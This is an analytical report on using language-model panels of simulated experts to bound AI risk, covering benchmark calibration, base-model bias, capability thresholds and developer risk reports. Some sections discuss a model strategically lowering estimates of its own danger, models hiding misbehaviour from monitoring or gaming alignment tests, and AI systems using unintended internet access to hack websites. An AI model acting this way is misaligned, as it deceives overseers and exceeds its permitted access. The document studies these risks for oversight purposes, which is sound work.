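Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi is named after the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. In Scalable Delphi, language models play all the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. Lorenz and Fritz began with benchmark results they could check.

The tests used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for different AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and had five personas estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

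Memory doesn't seem to explain the accuracy. When the models had to recall Cybench results without seeing any others, their errors were about three to four times larger. The names of the agents mattered much more. When the agents and the benchmark were both anonymous, the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, the newest of the three benchmarks. Guessing near the average of the visible results would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average.

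Once the models knew the agents' names, they could place each agent between stronger and weaker ones. One persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than models scoring 60% and 38% but stronger than one scoring 22.5%, so a figure around 30% fitted best. This method works well when there are similar agents both above and below the one being estimated. On CyberGym, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. An assessor who wants a bound on harm from the next generation of AI also has no stronger system to compare it with.

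The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses and contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

Correlation can be high even when the ranges are this poor. Success rates on BountyBench run from 0% to 90%, so estimates that are typically six points off still put the agents in nearly the right order. But if a persona gives a range of 30% to 40% and the true rate is 45%, the range does not contain the true rate. An assessor who needs an upper bound should therefore give little weight to a reported correlation of 0.98.

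### The choice of base model

Lorenz and Fritz then gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to panels built on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Both panels' probability estimates tracked the human medians well, but the panels disagreed with each other on counts, especially for the most capable hypothetical AI. The table shows the median answers after discussion.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
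|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. SaferAI had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of quantities than the human panel, but Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, gave about 13 times the human experts' figure. So assessors can't correct simulated experts in general by scaling their estimates up.

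The written explanations don't show why the estimates differ. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated ransomware market, but their estimates of the number of attackers differed by more than a factor of six. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label 1,862 explanations from people and models by 11 patterns of reasoning. Beyond the effects of the panel and the question, those patterns accounted for less than 2% of the variation in estimates. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying estimate is right.

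### Why panel spread understates uncertainty

Disagreement within a panel of simulated experts is a poor measure of its uncertainty, and placing an upper bound near the highest answer is a poor way to account for that uncertainty. In the first round of the ransomware questions, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas on the same base model, and by 4.8 points between base models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary and a round of revision, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between base models was still 4.4.

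A simple equation explains the difference. Let θ be the true value, b an error that every persona makes because they all run on the same model, and eᵢ an error particular to persona i. The persona's estimate is

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ.

Subtracting one persona's estimate from another's cancels both θ and b, so the spread of the panel reflects only the eᵢ. Adding more personas averages out the eᵢ but does not change b. If five personas on one model agree on 40% to within half a point, an assessor might report 39% to 41%, although the same personas on another model could easily have agreed on 44%.

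Using several base models gives a better idea of how large b might be. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors that no comparison between them can reveal. When setting an upper bound, it is best to treat disagreement between models as the minimum uncertainty.

Discussion makes the problem worse because it narrows the spread without necessarily improving the answers. People also move toward the group, but in this comparison the human panel stayed more divided than either panel of models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and disagreement between base models rather than the final spread.

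### The ambiguous ransom question

Discussion can remove a useful warning, as it did with one question about the ransomware scenario. In the scenario's worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays, is therefore $165,000. The question asked for the average ransom without specifying clearly enough which figure to start from.

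The human experts all worked from $550,000. On each base model, four of the five personas started from $165,000 and one, the dissenter, started from $550,000. In the Opus panel, the dissenter first estimated $575,000. The mediator then reported that the panel's average was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. The dissenter cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. In the GPT panel, the dissenter kept its figure and pointed out that the others were probably mixing the size of ransoms with the chance of payment.

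Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question to ask for the average among victims who pay, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of capability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level. Rerunning the models was easy, whereas a human panel would have had to reconvene.

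The same confusion might explain part of SaferAI's result. The lower starting figure, $165,000, is exactly 70% below $550,000, and 70% was the largest gap that Murray and colleagues reported between the models and the human panel on quantities. That could be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models and prompts. Still, some of the apparent caution or ignorance of simulated experts may come from interpreting the question differently.

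Lorenz and Fritz treat the human reading as the correct one, but the literal wording of the question refers to the average over all successful attacks, which favours the lower figure. The right figure for the risk model depends on the rest of the calculation. If a later step multiplies by the 30% payment rate, starting from $165,000 counts that rate twice. If no later step does, starting from $550,000 overstates ransom payments by a factor of 3.3. Checking whether the language models agree with the human experts can't show whether the risk model contains either mistake.

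### Rerunning the ice-sheet panel

To test another field, Lorenz and Fritz repeated Bamber and colleagues' expert panel on ice sheets and sea level. Five personas, including a specialist in Greenland's glaciers and an ice-sheet modeler, gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the same three ice sheets, at dates from 2050 to 2300. Lorenz and Fritz compared the results with the 14 usable sets of human answers.

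In the hotter of two warming scenarios, both models' medians for 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, Opus 4.1's median had reached the human panel's, while GPT-5.1's was still near half, a factor of 2.6 below Opus 4.1's. The human and simulated panels all gave upwardly skewed distributions that widened over time, unlike the simulated experts in SaferAI's study. The original paper could have been in both models' training data, but if it was, they evidently didn't just copy its estimates.

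They also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements made after the original study. The medians fell by 11% to 28%. The median for 2300 in the hotter scenario fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres, and the 95% quantile fell by 13%.

Lorenz and Fritz present this as a demonstration that panels can take in new evidence, and do not claim that the size of the change is right. There is reason to doubt that it is, because the new data covered six years for Greenland and three for Antarctica, and differed from the earlier trend by less than the measurement error. A few years in which the ice behaved as before are weak evidence about whether an ice sheet will collapse in the next three centuries, yet they lowered the upper bound noticeably. An assessor who reruns a panel whenever new data arrive should check that uneventful years don't steadily lower the upper bound.

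### What agreement with human experts can show

SaferAI published its own validation work in a technical report, *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation* (Otter Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Murray and colleagues cite it as finding that simulated experts tend to match the more conservative human experts, meaning those who expect AI to add less risk. Someone setting a safe upper bound would normally use "conservative" for estimates that assume more risk.

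Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the report shows simulated experts can give coherent estimates that point in a plausible direction. They add that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms, and that human groups disagree so much on these topics that the human baseline is uncertain too. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, and several of its authors are members of SaferAI.

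An earlier SaferAI study, from March 2025, illustrates the second problem. Two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with access to an AI would succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1, its answers were 5.0 points from the first panel's, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel's. How closely GPT-5.1 agrees with human experts therefore depends on which panel was recruited.

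Disagreement between a model and an expert panel is more informative than agreement. If their estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one is wrong by a factor of three or more, and the assessor knows to investigate. Agreement could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely because the model learned from reports that such experts write and read, and both start from the same worksheet.

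Agreement shows that a model can stand in for a trusted panel at a far lower cost. All of Lorenz and Fritz's reported runs together cost about $530. But most of the specialists in the professional panels that Colson and Cooke examined were badly calibrated, so a model that exactly matched such specialists' 95% quantiles would often set its upper bounds too low.

### What remains unvalidated

Some workshop participants were wary of simulated experts because the method is new and lacks empirical support. Others wanted to test it because few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues list the validity of simulated experts across different risks as a research priority, and they give comparing base models a higher priority than comparing prompts. Lorenz and Fritz's results support that order, since changing the base model moved the estimates much more than changing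 the persona did.

They also raise a problem of circularity, because the tool that estimates the danger of AI systems is itself an AI system. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will influence how people treat models like it, and adjust them for that reason. An assessor could catch this on a question with a known answer, but nobody knows how many attackers would misuse a future AI, so a low estimate made for strategic reasons would look the same as an honest one. Jackson and colleagues call for rigorous validation of these estimates and for combining them with human oversight, but don't conclude that assessors should stop using them.

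Controlled trials could check parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices but not others access to an AI and compare how often each group completes a task, such as a simulated attack. The result can replace or test an estimated probability for one step. But simulated and human experts already agree most closely on probabilities. Trials cannot measure how many criminal groups will adopt a new tool, and they can test only existing AI systems.

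Other checks examine how the risk model behaves. If varying a factor widely hardly changes the total, an error in that factor matters less. If several risk models built on different assumptions rank safeguards in the same order, a developer can trust the ranking more, even when the models' damage estimates differ. Neither check helps much with an upper bound, because the bound depends on the size of the damage. Several models could agree on the best safeguard even if all their tails were too light.

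Even accurate bounds for every modeled scenario would not bound the total risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that models built from selected scenarios may work as lower bounds, because they leave out all other scenarios. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only economic harm from cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues state that their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack.

Murray and colleagues call for more tests of simulated experts on questions whose answers can be checked. For tail bounds, the most useful tests would ask for upper quantiles of counts and sums of money, since models and experts differ most on those estimates. For example, researchers could ask a panel for the 95% quantile of the number of ransomware groups that security firms will report next quarter, or of the average ransom paid, and count how often the real figure is higher. Both published projects compared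 best guesses in detail, but neither counted how often the truth exceeded a simulated expert's upper bound at a stated level.

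## Using an uncertain upper bound to set capability thresholds

An upper bound on a risk affects a decision only once there is a limit to compare it with. One such limit is a risk threshold, the maximum acceptable probability of a stated harm over a stated time. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to adding safeguards or halting. To set one, a developer still has to judge that systems below it are safe enough, so a risk bound that is too low can lead to a capability threshold that is too high.

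### What developers commit to

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capability as that which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as that which could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework specifies how bad an outcome has to be but not how likely. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise defines its critical capability levels by what a model could help someone do, and sets no maximum probability. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That limit applies to a rate of behaviour, which developers can measure in a test, rather than to the probability of a catastrophe.

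Anthropic rates risks in words in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for automated research is progress at twice the pace before AI assistance. For misalignment, the company argued that its evidence supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This resembles widening an interval, but a reader can't tell whether the company allowed for a factor of two or a hundred.

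### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The Commission's staff also use a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage. They compare these limits with mean estimates, not with upper bounds.

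Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures, from one in 100,000 flight hours for major failures to one in a billion for catastrophic ones. They also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, and this protects passengers when the calculation is wrong.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss similar limits for AI. One could, for example, cap how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

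The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a similar combination. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may express the result in words, a matrix or numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. When a language model supplies the bounds, its coverage on resolved questions is evidence of that accuracy.

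### A pass that becomes a fail

Suppose a developer will deploy a system only if the 95% quantile of its yearly risk of causing some catastrophe is below 10 in 100,000. A language model estimates this risk, giving a median of 2 in 100,000 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 8 in 100,000. The upper end of the interval is the stated 95% quantile, which is below the threshold, so the system passes.

Now suppose the model's 90% intervals really contain the truth only 75% of the time. Correcting the bound requires four assumptions:

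- The median is right.
- Uncertainty about the yearly risk follows a lognormal curve.
- Misses split evenly between the two ends.
- Coverage on the test questions carries over to this one.

The truth then exceeds the upper end 12.5% of the time, which makes the upper end an 87.5% quantile. On a bell curve, that quantile lies 1.15 standard deviations above the middle instead of 1.645. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is therefore ln(4)/1.15, or 1.205, and the corrected 95% quantile is

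2 in 100,000 × e^(1.645 × 1.205) = 14.5 in 100,000.

| | 90% interval as stated | Interval really covers 75% |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.843 | 1.205 |
| 95% quantile | 8 in 100,000 | 14.5 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the true risk is above the limit | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| Mean | 2.9 in 100,000 | 4.1 in 100,000 |

The system now fails. Under these assumptions, it passes only if the intervals' true coverage is at least 84%, but the best model in QuantSightBench reached 79%. Showing that coverage is above 84% would take about 300 resolved questions, even for a forecaster whose true coverage is 90%.

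The other assumptions matter as much. If all the misses lay above the interval, the 95% quantile would be about 59 in 100,000. If the true median were above 2.5 in 100,000, the system would fail even with an interval of the right width.

The result also depends on which rule the regulator uses. Under a nuclear-style rule that compares the mean with the limit, the system passes in both columns, and would keep passing until coverage fell below 56%. The mean is the probability that someone with this uncertainty should assign to a catastrophe next year, so it suits a regulator who wants to limit the expected number of catastrophes across many systems. A regulator who wants to be confident that each system is below the limit needs the quantile, which is far more sensitive to overprecision.

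### From the risk limit to a capability threshold

The same error can set a capability threshold too high. Suppose the system in the example scores 60 on a hacking benchmark, and that yearly risk doubles with every ten points. If the developer uses the stated interval, the 95% quantile reaches the limit at a score of 63, so the developer sets the threshold there. With the corrected interval, the threshold would be 55, which the system has already passed.

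The developer also needs a margin for progress between tests. If scores rise by three points a month and the developer tests every three months, a new model could score nine points higher before the next test, so added safeguards should start at a score of about 46. All of this depends on the assumed link between score and risk, which is an expert judgement.

### Forecasts of when models will cross a threshold

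Developers also need to know how soon they will reach a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Forecasts of this timing can be years too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, introduced in the first section, most participants expected language models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

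That result was one of the conditions behind the median expert's higher estimate, a 1.5% yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic. The experts also expected that safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%. If these medians are right, a society that met all the conditions and introduced both measures five years late would raise its chance of such an epidemic by about five percentage points.

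Superforecasters also predicted too late a date for AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad. A developer should therefore plan from an early quantile of the crossing date, such as the date with only a 5% chance that the threshold is crossed sooner, and expect even that date to be too late.

People sometimes can't agree whether a model has already crossed a capability threshold. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, considered this question in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model should reach a threshold with a safety margin before it becomes dangerous.

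### Judging a bound without a frequency record

There is no record of how often misaligned AI causes catastrophes, so a reviewer of Anthropic's misalignment rating has to judge the argument for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

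A clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring is more likely to miss a problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1% if monitoring would miss the tendency 10% of the time, but only to about 8% if monitoring would miss it 80% of the time.

There is some evidence about how much goes unnoticed. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it later reviewed its records. The essay *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

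Anthropic decomposes the risk into factors that are correlated, which weakens its argument. It separates known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects many kinds of input, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Several of Anthropic's claims depend on its first, that models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims fail if the first is false.

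Suppose there is a 10% chance that models are good at hiding misbehaviour. If they are not, widespread misalignment has a probability of 1%, and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the resulting harm. If they are, those figures rise to 30% and 90%. An assessor who averages each figure across the two cases gets 3.9% and 18%, and multiplying these averages gives an expected harm of 0.7% of the possible total. The correct figure is 2.8%, about four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which models are good at hiding misbehaviour.

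METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February claim that risk from automated research was "very low", but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer who needs a bound before deployment can't wait for that kind of evidence.

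### Numbers or capabilities

The main argument for numerical limits is that capability thresholds don't measure the risk itself. Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who doesn't measure risk can't know how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the safeguard is sufficient. Tests of separate capabilities also miss how those capabilities combine and how attackers and their targets behave. Experts who disagree can use numerical estimates to find which factor they differ on.

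But a numerical limit is only as useful as the estimate compared with it. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most of the ways a system might fail, while general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. In the worked example, a modest and realistic error in coverage was enough to reverse the decision.

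The main advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test capabilities before anyone gets hurt. Developers can also act without a precise estimate. For example, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a biological threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards to the model in May 2025 because it could not rule this out.

But capability tests also need upper bounds, and these are getting harder to find. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but the tasks could not provide one. Results also depend on the choice of test. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased Anthropic model was only about a month of progress ahead on a general index, but scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

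Developers can also change either kind of threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects companies to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's current policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A numerical limit is harder to reword, but a developer under pressure can lower its risk estimate instead.

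Koessler and colleagues' recommendation therefore still looks right for language-model estimates. An assessor can use these estimates to decide how large a safety margin should be, as in the benchmark example, without approving a system solely on the basis of a bound of 8 in 100,000. If testers can't establish that a model is below a capability threshold, the developer should treat it as being above the threshold.

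### When the developer's own model makes the estimate

A developer earns money by deploying its systems, so it has a reason to prefer low risk estimates. A language model gives it many ways to get one without lying. Suppose five prompts seem equally reasonable, and their answers vary by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). On average, the lowest of the five will be about 3.6 times lower than the median. A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until the answer looks plausible can introduce this bias without noticing. The team can prevent this by fixing the model, prompt and number of runs in advance, or by publishing every result.

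A harder problem arises when a model assesses the danger it poses itself. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. People can check such criticism, so it is useful whatever the model's motives. Approval is much less useful, because a dangerous model that could hide its aims would also approve.

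Using another company's model removes the developer's control over how the estimator was trained, but the two models may share errors. Human evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the developer they assess, and announces that the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

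The terms of past reviews partly support that objection. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluator. Trade secrets limit what they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A language model's risk bounds should be easier for outsiders to check. A developer could publish the prompts, the intervals and the model's coverage on resolved questions without revealing how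 it trains its models. An outside body could choose the test questions and keep them secret until the model had answered.
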